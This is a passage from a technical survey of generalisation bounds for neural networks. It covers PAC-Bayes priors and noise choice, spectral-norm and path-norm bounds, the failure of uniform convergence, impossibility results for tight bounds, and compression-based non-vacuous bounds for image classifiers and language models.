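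The choice of the prior's centre can make a large difference to the KL divergence. A network with a million weights, whose initial values have standard deviation 0.05, has an initial weight vector w₀ of length about 50. If training moves the weights by 10 in a direction perpendicular to w₀, they end up 10 from initialisation but about 51 from zero. The KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from the prior's centre, so it would be about 26 times larger with a prior centred at zero than with one centred at w₀.

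The posterior is centred on the trained weights w, with independent noise of standard deviation σ on every weight. The simplest prior has the same σ, since a mismatch is expensive. If the prior's noise were twice as large as the posterior's, each weight would add about 0.32 to the KL divergence because of the difference in width alone, or 318,000 for a million weights. With equal noise, the formula reduces to

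KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

The number of weights does not appear here, but it can affect the distance. If every weight moves by 0.01, the distance is 10 for a network with a million weights and 100 for one with 100 million. Zhang and colleagues report a common belief that the KL term grows rapidly with the number of parameters and makes the bound vacuous.

The bound also depends on r(Q), the average training error of the noisy networks. We can't compute this average exactly, so we draw many noisy copies of the network, measure the training error of each and take the mean. Dziugaite and Roy correct for the limited number of draws with another small-kl bound. If 1,000 draws have a mean training error of 10%, the true average is at most 13.4% with 99% confidence. With 10,000 draws, the limit is 11.0%.

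### Choosing the noise size

Doubling the noise scale σ divides the bound's KL divergence by four, but it also raises the bound's other term, the average training error of the noisy networks. Jiang and colleagues choose the largest σ that keeps this error at or below 10%. They find it by binary search, assuming that more noise always means more error.

An older method, from Langford and Caruana (2001), sets a separate noise size for each weight by searching for the largest change in that weight that raises the training error by no more than, for example, one percentage point. They applied it to networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy point out that it fails in large modern networks, where a single weight often has a negligible effect on the training error.

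σ is also part of the prior, so choosing it after training requires a union bound over a list of values fixed in advance. Jiang and colleagues search fewer than 20,000 values and give each an equal share of δ, which adds ln 20,000 ≈ 9.9 to the numerator. Dziugaite and Roy allow an infinite list of prior variances by giving the j-th one a share of 6δ/(π²j²). These shares add up to δ, and choosing the hundredth variance adds 9.7 to the numerator. Both additions are tiny compared with a KL divergence of 20,000.

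Suppose a network trained on 50,000 examples ends up at a distance of 10 from the prior mean, and σ = 0.05. The KL divergence is 10²/(2 × 0.05²) = 20,000, and the complexity term, the square root in McAllester's bound, is √(20,000/(2 × 50,000)) ≈ 0.45. At a distance of 20, the KL divergence is 80,000 and the complexity term is about 0.89. The bounds in the table add a noisy training error of 10% and include the penalty for searching 20,000 values of σ. They use δ = 0.05 and do not correct for the number of draws.

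| Distance from prior mean | σ | KL divergence | Complexity term | McAllester bound on risk | Small-kl bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.45 | 54.7% | 52.0% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 80,000 | 0.89 | 99.5% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5,000 | 0.22 | 32.4% | 28.3% |

With ten equally common classes, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so an error bound of 88.1% is almost worthless. If two optimizers reached equally accurate networks but one moved the weights twice as far, that difference alone could turn a weak guarantee into a nearly vacuous one.

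The third row shows the effect of a flatter minimum. A minimum is flat if the training error stays low over a wide region around the trained weights, and sharp if small changes to the weights raise it quickly. At a flatter minimum, we can add more noise to the weights before the training error reaches 10%, so we can use a larger σ. Doubling σ cuts the KL divergence to a quarter, which exactly offsets the effect of doubling the distance.

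Dziugaite and Roy connect this with an older argument by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber about description length. Preserving the training error requires writing the weights with many digits in a sharp minimum, but fewer in a flat one. Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis is that SGD finds good solutions only when a relatively large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them.

### From the noisy network to the deployed one

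The bound applies to a network that draws fresh weights from the posterior for every prediction. Dziugaite and Roy note that it also limits the expected error of a network whose weights are drawn only once. A particular draw can still be worse than average. If the expected error is 10%, up to half of the draws could have an error of 20%.

In practice, people deploy the trained weights without noise. The trained network is often more accurate than its noisy copies, but McAllester's theorem does not guarantee this. Zhang and Louis acknowledge the same limitation in the marginal-likelihood bound, a PAC-Bayes bound over functions instead of weights.

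One way to reach the deployed network, a step called derandomisation, is to require the noise to leave its predictions nearly unchanged. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, do this with margins. They assume that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every class score by less than γ/4 on all possible inputs. The risk of the trained network itself is then at most

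(share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 4√( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(6n/δ) ) / (n − 1) )

The proof discards the noise draws that change any score by γ/4 or more, so the margins of the remaining noisy networks differ from the trained network's by less than γ/2. Wherever the trained network makes an error, these noisy networks therefore all have a margin below γ/2. If one of them has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, the trained network's margin there is at most γ. We can therefore apply McAllester's theorem to the noisy networks at a margin of γ/2 and carry the result over to the trained one.

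Derandomisation loosens the bound in several ways. Correct predictions with small margins now count as errors, and discarding draws can roughly double the KL divergence. The noise must also be harmless on every possible input, including ones that never occur, which usually forces σ to be much smaller. Even if σ could stay at 0.05 in the example above, the complexity term would rise from 0.45 to 2.5. Most of this increase comes from using an older version of McAllester's theorem with larger constants; the version used earlier would give about 0.63.

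*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) takes up the problem of bounding the trained network as it is.

### A spectral-norm bound from PAC-Bayes

Neyshabur and colleagues used the margin argument to derive a bound from the weight norms alone, without running any noisy networks. For this they needed to know how far noise in the weights can move the output. Let U_i be the noise added to layer i of a ReLU network with d layers, and let B be the largest input length. If the spectral norm of each U_i is at most 1/d times that of W_i, the output changes by at most

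e · B · ∏ ‖W_i‖₂ · Σ ( ‖U_i‖₂ / ‖W_i‖₂ )

Here e ≈ 2.72. The proof tracks the error through the layers, as for the spectral margin bound, but each layer multiplies the existing error by at most (1 + 1/d)‖W_i‖₂ and adds a new error of at most ‖U_i‖₂ times the length of the layer's input. After d layers, the factors of 1 + 1/d multiply to at most e.

The derivation next rescales the layers so that all have the same spectral norm β, which leaves the function of a ReLU network unchanged if the product of the norms stays the same. For layers of width h, the spectral norm of the Gaussian noise is at most σ√(2h ln(4dh)) in every layer at once, with probability at least one half. Neyshabur and colleagues then choose σ small enough to keep the output change below γ/4:

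σ = γ / ( 42 · d · B · β^(d−1) · √( h ln(4dh) ) )

Since σ depends on β, which is known only after training, they also take a union bound over a grid of approximate values of β. Putting σ into the KL formula, with a prior centred at zero, gives a complexity term of order

√( ( B² d² h ln(dh) · ∏‖W_i‖₂² · Σ( ‖W_i‖_F² / ‖W_i‖₂² ) + ln(dn/δ) ) / (γ²n) )

The product of spectral norms therefore affects the bound through the size of the noise, because in the worst case a network with large norms can tolerate very little noise.

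This worst case is very pessimistic. For a network with ten layers of width 1,000, each with a spectral norm of 1, and with input length and margin both equal to 1, the formula requires σ ≈ 0.000023. That is about 2,000 times smaller than the 0.05 in the earlier example. Even if every layer had rank one, which makes its Frobenius norm as small as possible, the complexity term for 50,000 examples would be about 1,700. With spectral norms of 2 and the same margin, it would be about 1.8 million.

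Neyshabur and colleagues describe the bounds that Dziugaite and Roy computed numerically as much tighter than their own. They also compare their bound with one based on the number of weights. Even when the product of spectral norms is no larger than the margin, their bound is better only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below √(h/d) times its spectral norm. In the example, the ratio of the two norms must be well below 10, and its largest possible value is about 32. Unstructured random matrices do not meet this condition.

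### Noise that differs between directions

The derivation above adds equal noise in every direction of weight space, but a network's output may be very sensitive to changes in some directions and barely affected by changes in others. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* therefore optimises the shape of the noise. It uses a sensitivity matrix A, chosen so that noise u changes the output by at most ‖Au‖. It then looks for the noise covariance σ²R that minimises the KL divergence while keeping the output change below γ/4 with probability at least 1/2.

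Solving a slightly simplified version of this problem gives

R = ( I + (16κ‖w‖²/γ²) · AᵀA )⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and κ ≈ 4.05. The formula reduces the noise in sensitive directions and leaves it nearly unchanged where A is close to zero. The proof also controls the length of the single vector Au instead of the spectral norm of the noise in each layer, which removes the factor ln(dh).

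The benefit depends on the structure of A. If all directions within a layer are equally sensitive, the factor h ln(dh) in the earlier bound becomes h². For ten layers of width 1,000, this makes the bound about ten times looser, ignoring constants. If the number of directions that matter equals the number of classes, K, the factor becomes K, and with ten classes the bound is about 30 times tighter. The framework's versions for convolutional networks replace the norms of the full weight matrices with those of the much smaller filters.

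The tighter results hold only for networks whose sensitivity has the assumed structure. Other networks require the looser version with equal sensitivity. The results for fully connected networks still contain the product of spectral norms.

### Full bounds and simplified surrogates

Evaluating a PAC-Bayes bound in full requires fixing the prior or list of priors in advance, estimating the noisy training error with a correction for the number of draws, computing the KL divergence, and accounting for every source of failure in δ. Dziugaite and Roy also optimise the posterior. Jiang and colleagues considered that this would take too much computation for the thousands of networks they compared, so they used simplified surrogates. Each surrogate is a generalisation measure, a number μ that corresponds to a complexity term of √(μ/n).

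| Surrogate | Formula for μ |
|---|---|
| Origin-centred | ‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10 |
| Initialisation-centred | ‖w − w₀‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10 |
| Magnitude-aware, initialisation-centred | ¼ Σ ln[ (ε² + (σ′² + 1)‖w − w₀‖²/N) / (ε² + σ′²(w_i − w₀,i)²) ] + ln(n/δ) + 10 |
| Flatness only | 1/σ² |
| Magnitude-aware flatness | 1/σ′² |

The 4σ² is the 2σ² in the KL formula multiplied by the 2 in the denominator of McAllester's bound, and the 10 accounts for the search over σ. With a distance of 10, σ = 0.05 and 50,000 examples, the initialisation-centred surrogate gives μ ≈ 10,025 and √(μ/n) ≈ 0.45, as in the worked example. Adding the noisy network's 10% training error brings this close to a valid bound for that network. The flatness measures omit the distance, so they are not even approximate bounds.

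The magnitude-aware surrogates use noise proportional to the size of each weight, because equal noise can flip the signs of many small weights. The noise on weight w_i has variance σ′²w_i² + ε², where ε = 0.001 keeps the variance above zero. As before, σ′ is the largest value that keeps the noisy training error at or below 10%. In the table's formula, the size of each weight is its distance from its initial value w₀,i, and the prior variance is the one that minimises the KL divergence. The origin-centred version replaces ‖w − w₀‖² in the numerator with ‖w‖².

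Unlike the simpler formulas, this formula adds a term for each of the N weights. If a million weights each move by 0.01 and σ′ = 0.5, then μ is about 395,000 and √(μ/n) is about 2.8.

Jiang and colleagues also define worst-case versions, which replace random noise with the most damaging change to the weights. They look for the largest α such that no change of at most α in each weight raises the training error above 10%. The origin-centred version is ‖w‖² ln(2N)/(4α²) + ln(n/δ) + 10. Finding the most damaging change requires gradient ascent, which is slow near a minimum because the gradients there are small, so they first add a little random noise to the weights.

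## How loose are these bounds, and why?

On ordinary trained networks, norm-based bounds are usually far above 100%, and some exceed the measured generalisation gap by dozens of orders of magnitude. Constants and other proof details explain only part of this. The bounds are loose mainly because they also cover networks that training would never produce.

### Published values

The largest published bound is for the ResNet-18 that Gonon and colleagues evaluated on ImageNet. The network's L1 path norm is 1.3 × 10^30, which gives a bound of about 1.6 × 10^29 on the gap between test and training loss. For comparison, a network that gives each of the 1,000 classes the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Gonon and colleagues estimate that the bound would have to shrink by roughly 30 orders of magnitude to match the gap they observed.

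Bounds based on products of layer norms look much better if one assumes that the norms are small. *PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives values of order √(10⁴/n) to √(10⁵/n) for common image classifiers, assuming that every layer has a spectral norm of about 1. With ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, √(10⁵/n) is about 0.28, which would be informative if the omitted constants were close to 1. On real trained networks, however, the bound is worse than simply counting parameters, according to the paper. Parameter counting is itself uninformative here, since for VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights, the union bound over 32-bit weights gives an allowance of about 3,500%.

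Other researchers have made the norms small during training. *On Tighter Generalization Bound for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares bounds on a simplified VGG-19, trained on CIFAR-10 with filters constrained to unit norm. Bounds based on spectral norms were much tighter than those based on Frobenius norms. The plotted values are estimates, because they use norms measured after training. The theorems strictly require limits fixed before training, which would be larger. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) constrained the spectral norms of its CIFAR-10 networks, but the convolutional layers still contributed larger norm factors than the fully connected ones, because a convolution applies the same filter to many patches of the image.

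Without such constraints, the results have been poor for years. Dziugaite and Roy reported in 2017 that the best Rademacher bounds they tried were vacuous for networks trained with SGD on real data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* still describes most norm-based bounds as vacuous, and a 2025 lecture at the University of Washington notes that such bounds are rarely below 1 when computed with real values. Some PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter.

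### Where the slack comes from

Union bounds over possible norms or noise sizes add very little to the looseness. With 50,000 examples, searching over 20,000 values of the noise size σ raises a PAC-Bayes bound by at most one percentage point.

Constants matter more. The spectral margin bound multiplies its norm term by about 5,900 for a network with layers of width 1,000. Removing that factor would reduce a bound of 1,000 to about 0.17, but would still leave a bound of 10^29 at about 10^25. In the ResNet-18 bound, the factors other than the path norm multiply to only about 0.12, so nearly all the looseness comes from the path norm.

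Products of layer norms are loose because they assume the worst alignment between layers. Ten layers with spectral norms of 2 can stretch a signal 1,024-fold only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. The path norm is never larger than the corresponding product of layer norms, and Gonon and colleagues show that rescaling the units can make the two equal. Using the path norm therefore removes the slack due to badly scaled layers, but it does not account for cancellation between paths. The network 100·ReLU(100x) − 100·ReLU(100x) always outputs zero, yet its L1 path norm is 20,000.

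*Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) calls the product of spectral norms "more of a technicality" because networks whose spectral norms all equal 1 still form a rich class of functions. It treats the distance between the weights and their reference matrices as the meaningful part of the bound. The paper may be right about what determines generalisation, but for unconstrained networks the product accounts for much of the bound's numerical size.

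The lower bounds from 2017 showed that some networks within the norm limits can fit noise so well that any bound covering all of them must be large, so a better proof cannot simply remove the product of norms. The natural remedy is to cover fewer networks, ideally only those the optimizer finds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that even this can fail.

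### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter first examined how the bounds change as the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step. They stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data had comparable margins.

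| Quantity | Growth with n | After a tenfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | falls to 37% of its earlier value |
| Distance from initialisation | at least n^0.4 | grows at least 2.5-fold |
| Product of spectral norms | n | grows tenfold |
| Spectral-norm bounds (Bartlett et al.; Neyshabur et al.) | at least n^0.68 | grow at least 4.8-fold |

Training on more data improved the networks but loosened the norm-based bounds. A bound based on the number of parameters shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Norm-based bounds replace the parameter count with norms, and these grew with n fast enough to outweigh the 1/√n factor.

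Nagarajan and Kolter found that the distance from initialisation still grew with the training set size n when they used larger margin thresholds. It also grew when they trained with the squared loss, so the cause was not just that cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights. Two networks trained from the same initial weights on independent datasets also moved further apart as n increased, so a better reference point would not have helped. For a PAC-Bayes bound with a fixed noise size σ, the complexity term is proportional to the distance divided by √n. At the measured rate, ten times more data would reduce this term by at most a fifth.

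The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the optimizer did matter. Zhang and Louis link some of these wrong trends to how norms scale with sample size in linear regression, which suggests that the cause is not specific to deep networks.

Nagarajan also considered whether a network might have a simple decision boundary but unusually large margins around its training points. He found no strong evidence for this in deep networks and began examining uniform convergence itself.

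### A problem on which uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, where D is much larger than n. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. Each noise coordinate is an independent Gaussian with variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise vector is about 32.

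The weights start at zero, and the learner takes one gradient step to increase y·h(x) on every training example. The signal weights become 2nu. The noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

On a new example, the signal contributes 4 to the margin, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000n, that standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than one new example in 10,000. On a training example, the noise weights contain that example's own noise vector, which adds about 32, for a total margin of about 36.

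If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label, the margins become roughly 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of these examples wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset has the same distribution as the original and is just as likely to occur.

Uniform convergence allows a bound to fail on a fraction δ of datasets, but these must be the same datasets for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all datasets, the bound must hold on both the dataset and its reversal. It therefore has to cover a classifier with test error below some small ε and 100% error on a dataset where the bound must hold. This forces the bound to be at least 1 − ε, which is nearly vacuous.

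This holds even when the class contains only classifiers that the learner produces, all with a test error below ε, so knowing more about the optimizer's implicit bias would not help. The linear Rademacher bound fails for a more familiar reason, which is that its complexity term does not shrink as the number of examples n grows. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length 5.7 and the margin is 36, so the term is 2 × 6√n × 5.7/(36√n) ≈ 1.9 for every n.

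The same thing can happen in a ReLU network. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, which again gives a dataset with the original distribution. The network misclassified every point in this new dataset. Near each training example, its decision boundary bulged outwards enough to enclose the nearest part of the other sphere.

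Nagarajan and Kolter prove their result for the linear classifier, but their evidence for the ReLU network comes from a trained example. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn decision boundaries that are simple at a large scale but have many small fluctuations near the training data.

### Replies to the counterexample

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, called the construction "a bit of a 'straw man'" because it uses no regularization, which is meant to limit the norms. The reviewer later raised the score, accepting that many earlier papers study unregularized training and that networks trained this way often generalise. Nagarajan and Kolter agree that uniform convergence might still work with weight decay.

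Another reviewer questioned whether the counterexamples resemble real networks. The counterexamples have unusually large outputs near their training points. The linear classifier, for example, has margins of 36 on training data and 4 on new data. The paper itself reports that deep networks show this effect only to a limited extent. This seems a serious objection to the conjecture, though it does not affect the theorem.

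Another possible solution is a one-sided bound, which limits only how far the test error can exceed the training error. Such a bound could ignore the dataset that makes uniform convergence fail in the counterexample, because the classifier does much worse on that dataset than on new data, which is the opposite of overfitting. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their theorem does not apply to purely one-sided bounds, but they see no easy way to derive one with existing tools. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually look one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples. According to a retrospective on the Alignment Forum, *Re: uniform convergence bounds, you say*, later attempts at one-sided bounds have had little practical success.

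Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, propose applying uniform convergence to a surrogate, a predictor Q that resembles the trained predictor h but has memorised less. They split the expected gap of h into three parts:

R(h) − r(h) = [R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − r(Q)] + [r(Q) − r(h)]

Uniform convergence only has to control the surrogate's own gap, R(Q) − r(Q). Other arguments can deal with the differences between h and Q.

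Their main example is linear regression with more features than training examples, where h is the smallest weight vector that fits all the noisy labels exactly. Under suitable conditions on the features, the risk of h approaches the variance of the label noise, the lowest possible value. Yet for any class that contains h with probability above 2/3, the uniform bound on the gap does not settle below 1.5 times that variance.

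The surrogate is the vector that the same method would find if the labels had no noise. Its average squared error on the actual noisy labels is about equal to the noise variance, and its gap does shrink uniformly to zero. A separate calculation shows that fitting the noise has only a small effect on new predictions. Negrea and colleagues describe this as splitting the explanation into two parts, only one of which uniform convergence provides.

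Nagarajan and Kolter had discussed a similar idea. In their linear problem, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with an informative bound, but this doesn't fully explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea and colleagues address this gap in their own examples by bounding R(h) − R(Q) directly. Computing their regression surrogate requires the noise-free labels, so the argument helps explain generalisation but does not certify a network. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) pursues surrogates that one can certify.

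### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns one method of proof. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar and co-authors (2023) asked whether any bound, regardless of proof method, can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and data distribution.

"Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found" calls a setting overparameterised when there are too few training examples, relative to the richness of the class, for any algorithm to learn reliably on every distribution that the class can fit. The number of weights therefore matters only through its effect on what the network can represent. The paper proves that in such a setting, no bound that depends only on the training data and the learned classifier, such as a margin bound, can be uniformly tight.

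For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and a coin toss sets the correct yes-or-no label of each. The training set is 100 random draws from these inputs, covering about 95 different ones. Alice's algorithm happens to have a built-in bias towards the correct labelling and returns it, so its risk is zero. Bob's algorithm memorises the training labels and guesses at random on the other 905 or so inputs, so its risk is about 45%.

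In both cases, the classifier is a random labelling that agrees with all 100 training examples. Someone who sees only the data and the classifier cannot tell whether it came from Alice or Bob. A formula that uses only these must therefore give about 45% or more to be valid for Bob, which makes it loose by about 45 percentage points for Alice.

Knowing the algorithm would settle this case, and some bounds use that knowledge. Gastpar and co-authors prove that even these bounds cannot be tight on all distributions if the algorithm is accurate on certain ones. An algorithm that favours certain labellings will return one of them whenever one fits the data. With few examples, a favoured labelling can fit by chance even when the correct labelling is quite different, and we cannot tell from the training data whether this has happened.

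These theorems do not rule out a tight bound for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data, such as SGD on photographs. "Every distribution" includes random labellings that nobody wants to learn. The authors stress that other interpretations of their results are possible, including that tightness is not what matters in a bound.

Wilson (2025) is more optimistic about the existing theory, arguing in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that PAC-Bayes bounds and countable-hypothesis bounds (such as the weighted union bound) can rigorously characterise how neural networks generalise. The two views are compatible because a bound with a well-chosen prior can be tight on the problems the prior favours and loose on others.

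### Which algorithms allow tight bounds

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers an average over a fixed family of distributions instead of every distribution. It defines a tight bound as existing if an estimate computed from the training data is within ε of the algorithm's risk with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of both the distribution and the data.

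Their negative results concern algorithms biased towards some set F of functions, meaning that the algorithm returns a function from F that fits the training data whenever one exists. In one theorem, F contains roughly 2^n functions, and any two of them agree on about half of all inputs. Every estimate of the risk then has a probability of at least 0.16 of being wrong by nearly 25 percentage points or more.

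If there are about 2^n incorrect functions, and each labelled example eliminates about half of those remaining, then about one is left after n examples, alongside the correct function. Both fit the training data equally well, but the algorithm's risk is zero if it picks the correct function and about 50% otherwise.

The other negative theorem uses the VC dimension of a class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d and there are at most √d/10 training examples, then there is a set F and a family of distributions for which every estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 1/6. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so d would have to be at least 250 billion for the theorem to apply, and image classifiers with tens of millions of weights probably have a smaller VC dimension than that. Gastpar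 and colleagues leave open what happens when the number of training examples is between √d and d.

A tight bound exists for any sufficiently stable algorithm, meaning one whose loss changes little when several training examples are removed. One can set some examples aside, train on the rest and measure the error on the examples left out. This error also estimates the risk after training on all the data, because stability keeps the two risks similar. The result is essentially a test-set bound, so its tightness does not mean that it explains anything.

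Gastpar and colleagues show that a tight bound exists if and only if the risk varies little once the training data are known. This nearly restates the problem, since nobody can estimate a quantity from the data if it still varies widely given the data. The condition is useful because it depends only on the algorithm and the family of distributions, whatever the norms of the weights. A bound can be tight even when the algorithm learns nothing. For example, a classifier that guesses labels by tossing a coin has a risk of exactly 50%, so a bound of 50% is tight.

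It is unclear whether ordinary deep learning is stable enough. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes stability as probably the only widely used technique for proving generalisation bounds besides uniform convergence, and one that can work where uniform convergence fails. But the reviewer who objected to the lack of regularization in the 2019 paper also doubted that the usual assumptions and constants in stability analysis are reasonable for deep networks. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives stability conditions for networks with the smallest norm among those that fit the training data, but an ordinary optimizer may not find one.

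### A loose bound can still rank networks

A bound that was always a million times the true generalisation gap would still rank networks correctly. Jiang and colleagues measured the main terms of several bounds separately because the remaining terms might be artefacts of the proofs. In the VGG-19 experiments on CIFAR-10, the generalisation error fell as the norm of the filters decreased.

A bound ranks networks correctly only if its ratio to the generalisation gap stays fairly steady across them. Testing this requires experiments that compare many networks, not just a measure of how tight the bound is. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment on MNIST, the ratio of the bounds to the test error rose at least 13-fold with each tenfold increase in training data, so the bounds were larger for networks trained on more data, even though those networks had lower test error.

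## How have some bounds been made informative, and what do they certify?

Researchers have obtained error bounds well below 100% for real networks mainly by choosing the PAC-Bayes posterior to make the bound small, learning the prior from part of the data, or compressing the network until a short code describes it. These bounds usually apply to a noisy or compressed version of the network, not to the one that ordinary training produces. The tightest bounds are now within a few percentage points of the measured error, even for language models with billions of weights, but for those models the complexity term covers only a small trained addition to weights that stay fixed.

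### Optimising the posterior

Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 method starts from a network trained with SGD. The trained weights become the centre of a Gaussian posterior, and each weight gets its own noise level. A second round of gradient descent then adjusts the centre, the noise levels and the prior's variance together to minimise the bound. Each step draws one noisy copy of the network, computes a smooth substitute for its training error, adds the complexity term and updates the parameters to reduce the sum. Weights that barely affect the output can then take on a lot of noise, which lowers the KL divergence.

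They tested the method on MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the optimised posterior had a KL divergence of 5,144 nats from the prior. With 55,000 training examples and a noisy training error of 2.8%, the small-kl form gives a bound of 16.1% on the noisy network's error. The noisy network's test error was 3.4%. The original SGD network had a test error of 1.8%, but the bound does not cover it.

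The bound is a weak guarantee, since it is nearly five times the true error on an easy problem. But its complexity term did depend on the data. When Dziugaite and Roy trained the same architecture on random labels, the KL divergence rose to about 200,000 nats and the bound became vacuous.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

A prior may depend on training examples, provided they are not used to evaluate the bound. We can therefore split the training set, train a network on the first part and centre the prior on the resulting weights. We then continue training from those weights to find the posterior, and use the second part to compute the training error and set n in the bound. The posterior usually stays close to the prior's centre because its training starts there.

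Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues developed this approach for noisy networks in 2021. *Bound to Disagree* applies their implementation to MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 20% of the training data for the prior on MNIST and 60% or 70% on CIFAR-10. The resulting bounds on the noisy network's error hold with 99% confidence. On MNIST, the bound was 2.3% and the test error was 0.8%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 14.0% and the test error was 11.3%.

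The KL divergences in these runs were 4.7 nats on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, smaller than the term ln(2√n/δ), which is about 10 and only secures the confidence level. Almost all the learning must therefore have happened before the bound was computed, and the second part of the data served mainly to measure the error of an already trained network. The result is close to a test-set bound. It is a good certificate, but it does little to explain why the first stage of training generalised.

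### Compressing the network

Compression avoids noise altogether. Suppose we fix a coding scheme in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Then the sum of 2^(−C) over all codewords, where C is a codeword's length in bits, is at most 1. We can therefore use 2^(−C) as the prior weight of the network that the codeword describes. The posterior puts all its probability on that one network, so the KL divergence is at most

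ln(1/P(h)) = C · ln 2

This is Langford's weighted union bound, with a file format setting the weight given to each network. Each bit in the file adds 0.693 nats to the bound's complexity term. A network with a million 32-bit parameters would add 22 million nats if stored uncompressed, so how tight the bound is depends on how far one can shrink the file without losing accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied the idea to ImageNet with a standard pipeline for training and compressing networks. Their upper bound on the compressed network's error was 96.5%. Guessing at random among the 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%, so the bound is only just informative, and they call their bounds far from tight.

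They also say that a useful result would require compressing a network with 10% training error and 30% test error to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size they achieved. That is 245,760 bits, or roughly 170,000 nats, which is 0.133 nats for each of the 1.28 million training images. The small-kl form of the bound then limits the error to about 32%. At ten times the size, with the same training error, the limit would be 84%.

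Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, shrank the file by restricting training itself. Their networks have weights of the form

w = w₀ + Pv

where w₀ holds the random initial weights, P is a fixed random matrix and v is a short vector. Only v is trained, and its length is known as the intrinsic dimension. Quantisation then rounds each entry of v to one of a few allowed values, and arithmetic coding gives shorter codes to the more frequent values. Anyone with the random seed can rebuild w₀ and P, so neither adds to the length of the code.

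*Bound to Disagree* reports results for a later version of this method, combined with a prior learned from part of the data. On CIFAR-10, a network pretrained on half of the training set and then adjusted with a code of about 30 bytes had a test error of 15.0% and a bound of 20.2%. On MNIST, the error was 0.9% and the bound was 2.5%. In an extensive search on CIFAR-10, the settings with the best bounds improved little, if at all, on the pretrained network. As with the noisy networks, most of the learning happened when the prior was trained.

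### From image classifiers to language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) extended compression bounds to language models in *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for large language models*. They trained a model with GPT-2's architecture to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Their method, SubLoRA, combines the short vector v with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices.

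The usual loss for language models has no upper limit, but the bound requires one, so a small uniform probability was mixed into every prediction to keep any token's probability from getting near zero. The resulting bound on the loss was about 12.1 bits per token. Assigning the same probability to every token in the vocabulary would give a loss of 15.6 bits, so the bound shows that the model learned something, but it is still far above the loss of a useful language model.

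Later papers get much tighter bounds by starting from a pretrained model. The pretrained weights become part of the fixed decoding procedure, so only the fine-tuning has to be encoded.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtain non-vacuous bounds for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and correct answers earn a reward. They first train a "teacher" with ordinary LoRA. They then train a "student" to imitate the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers, adjusting only 16 numbers in each of 249 places in the network. The student retains 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance. The teacher can be any size because the bound's penalty depends only on the student's final code.

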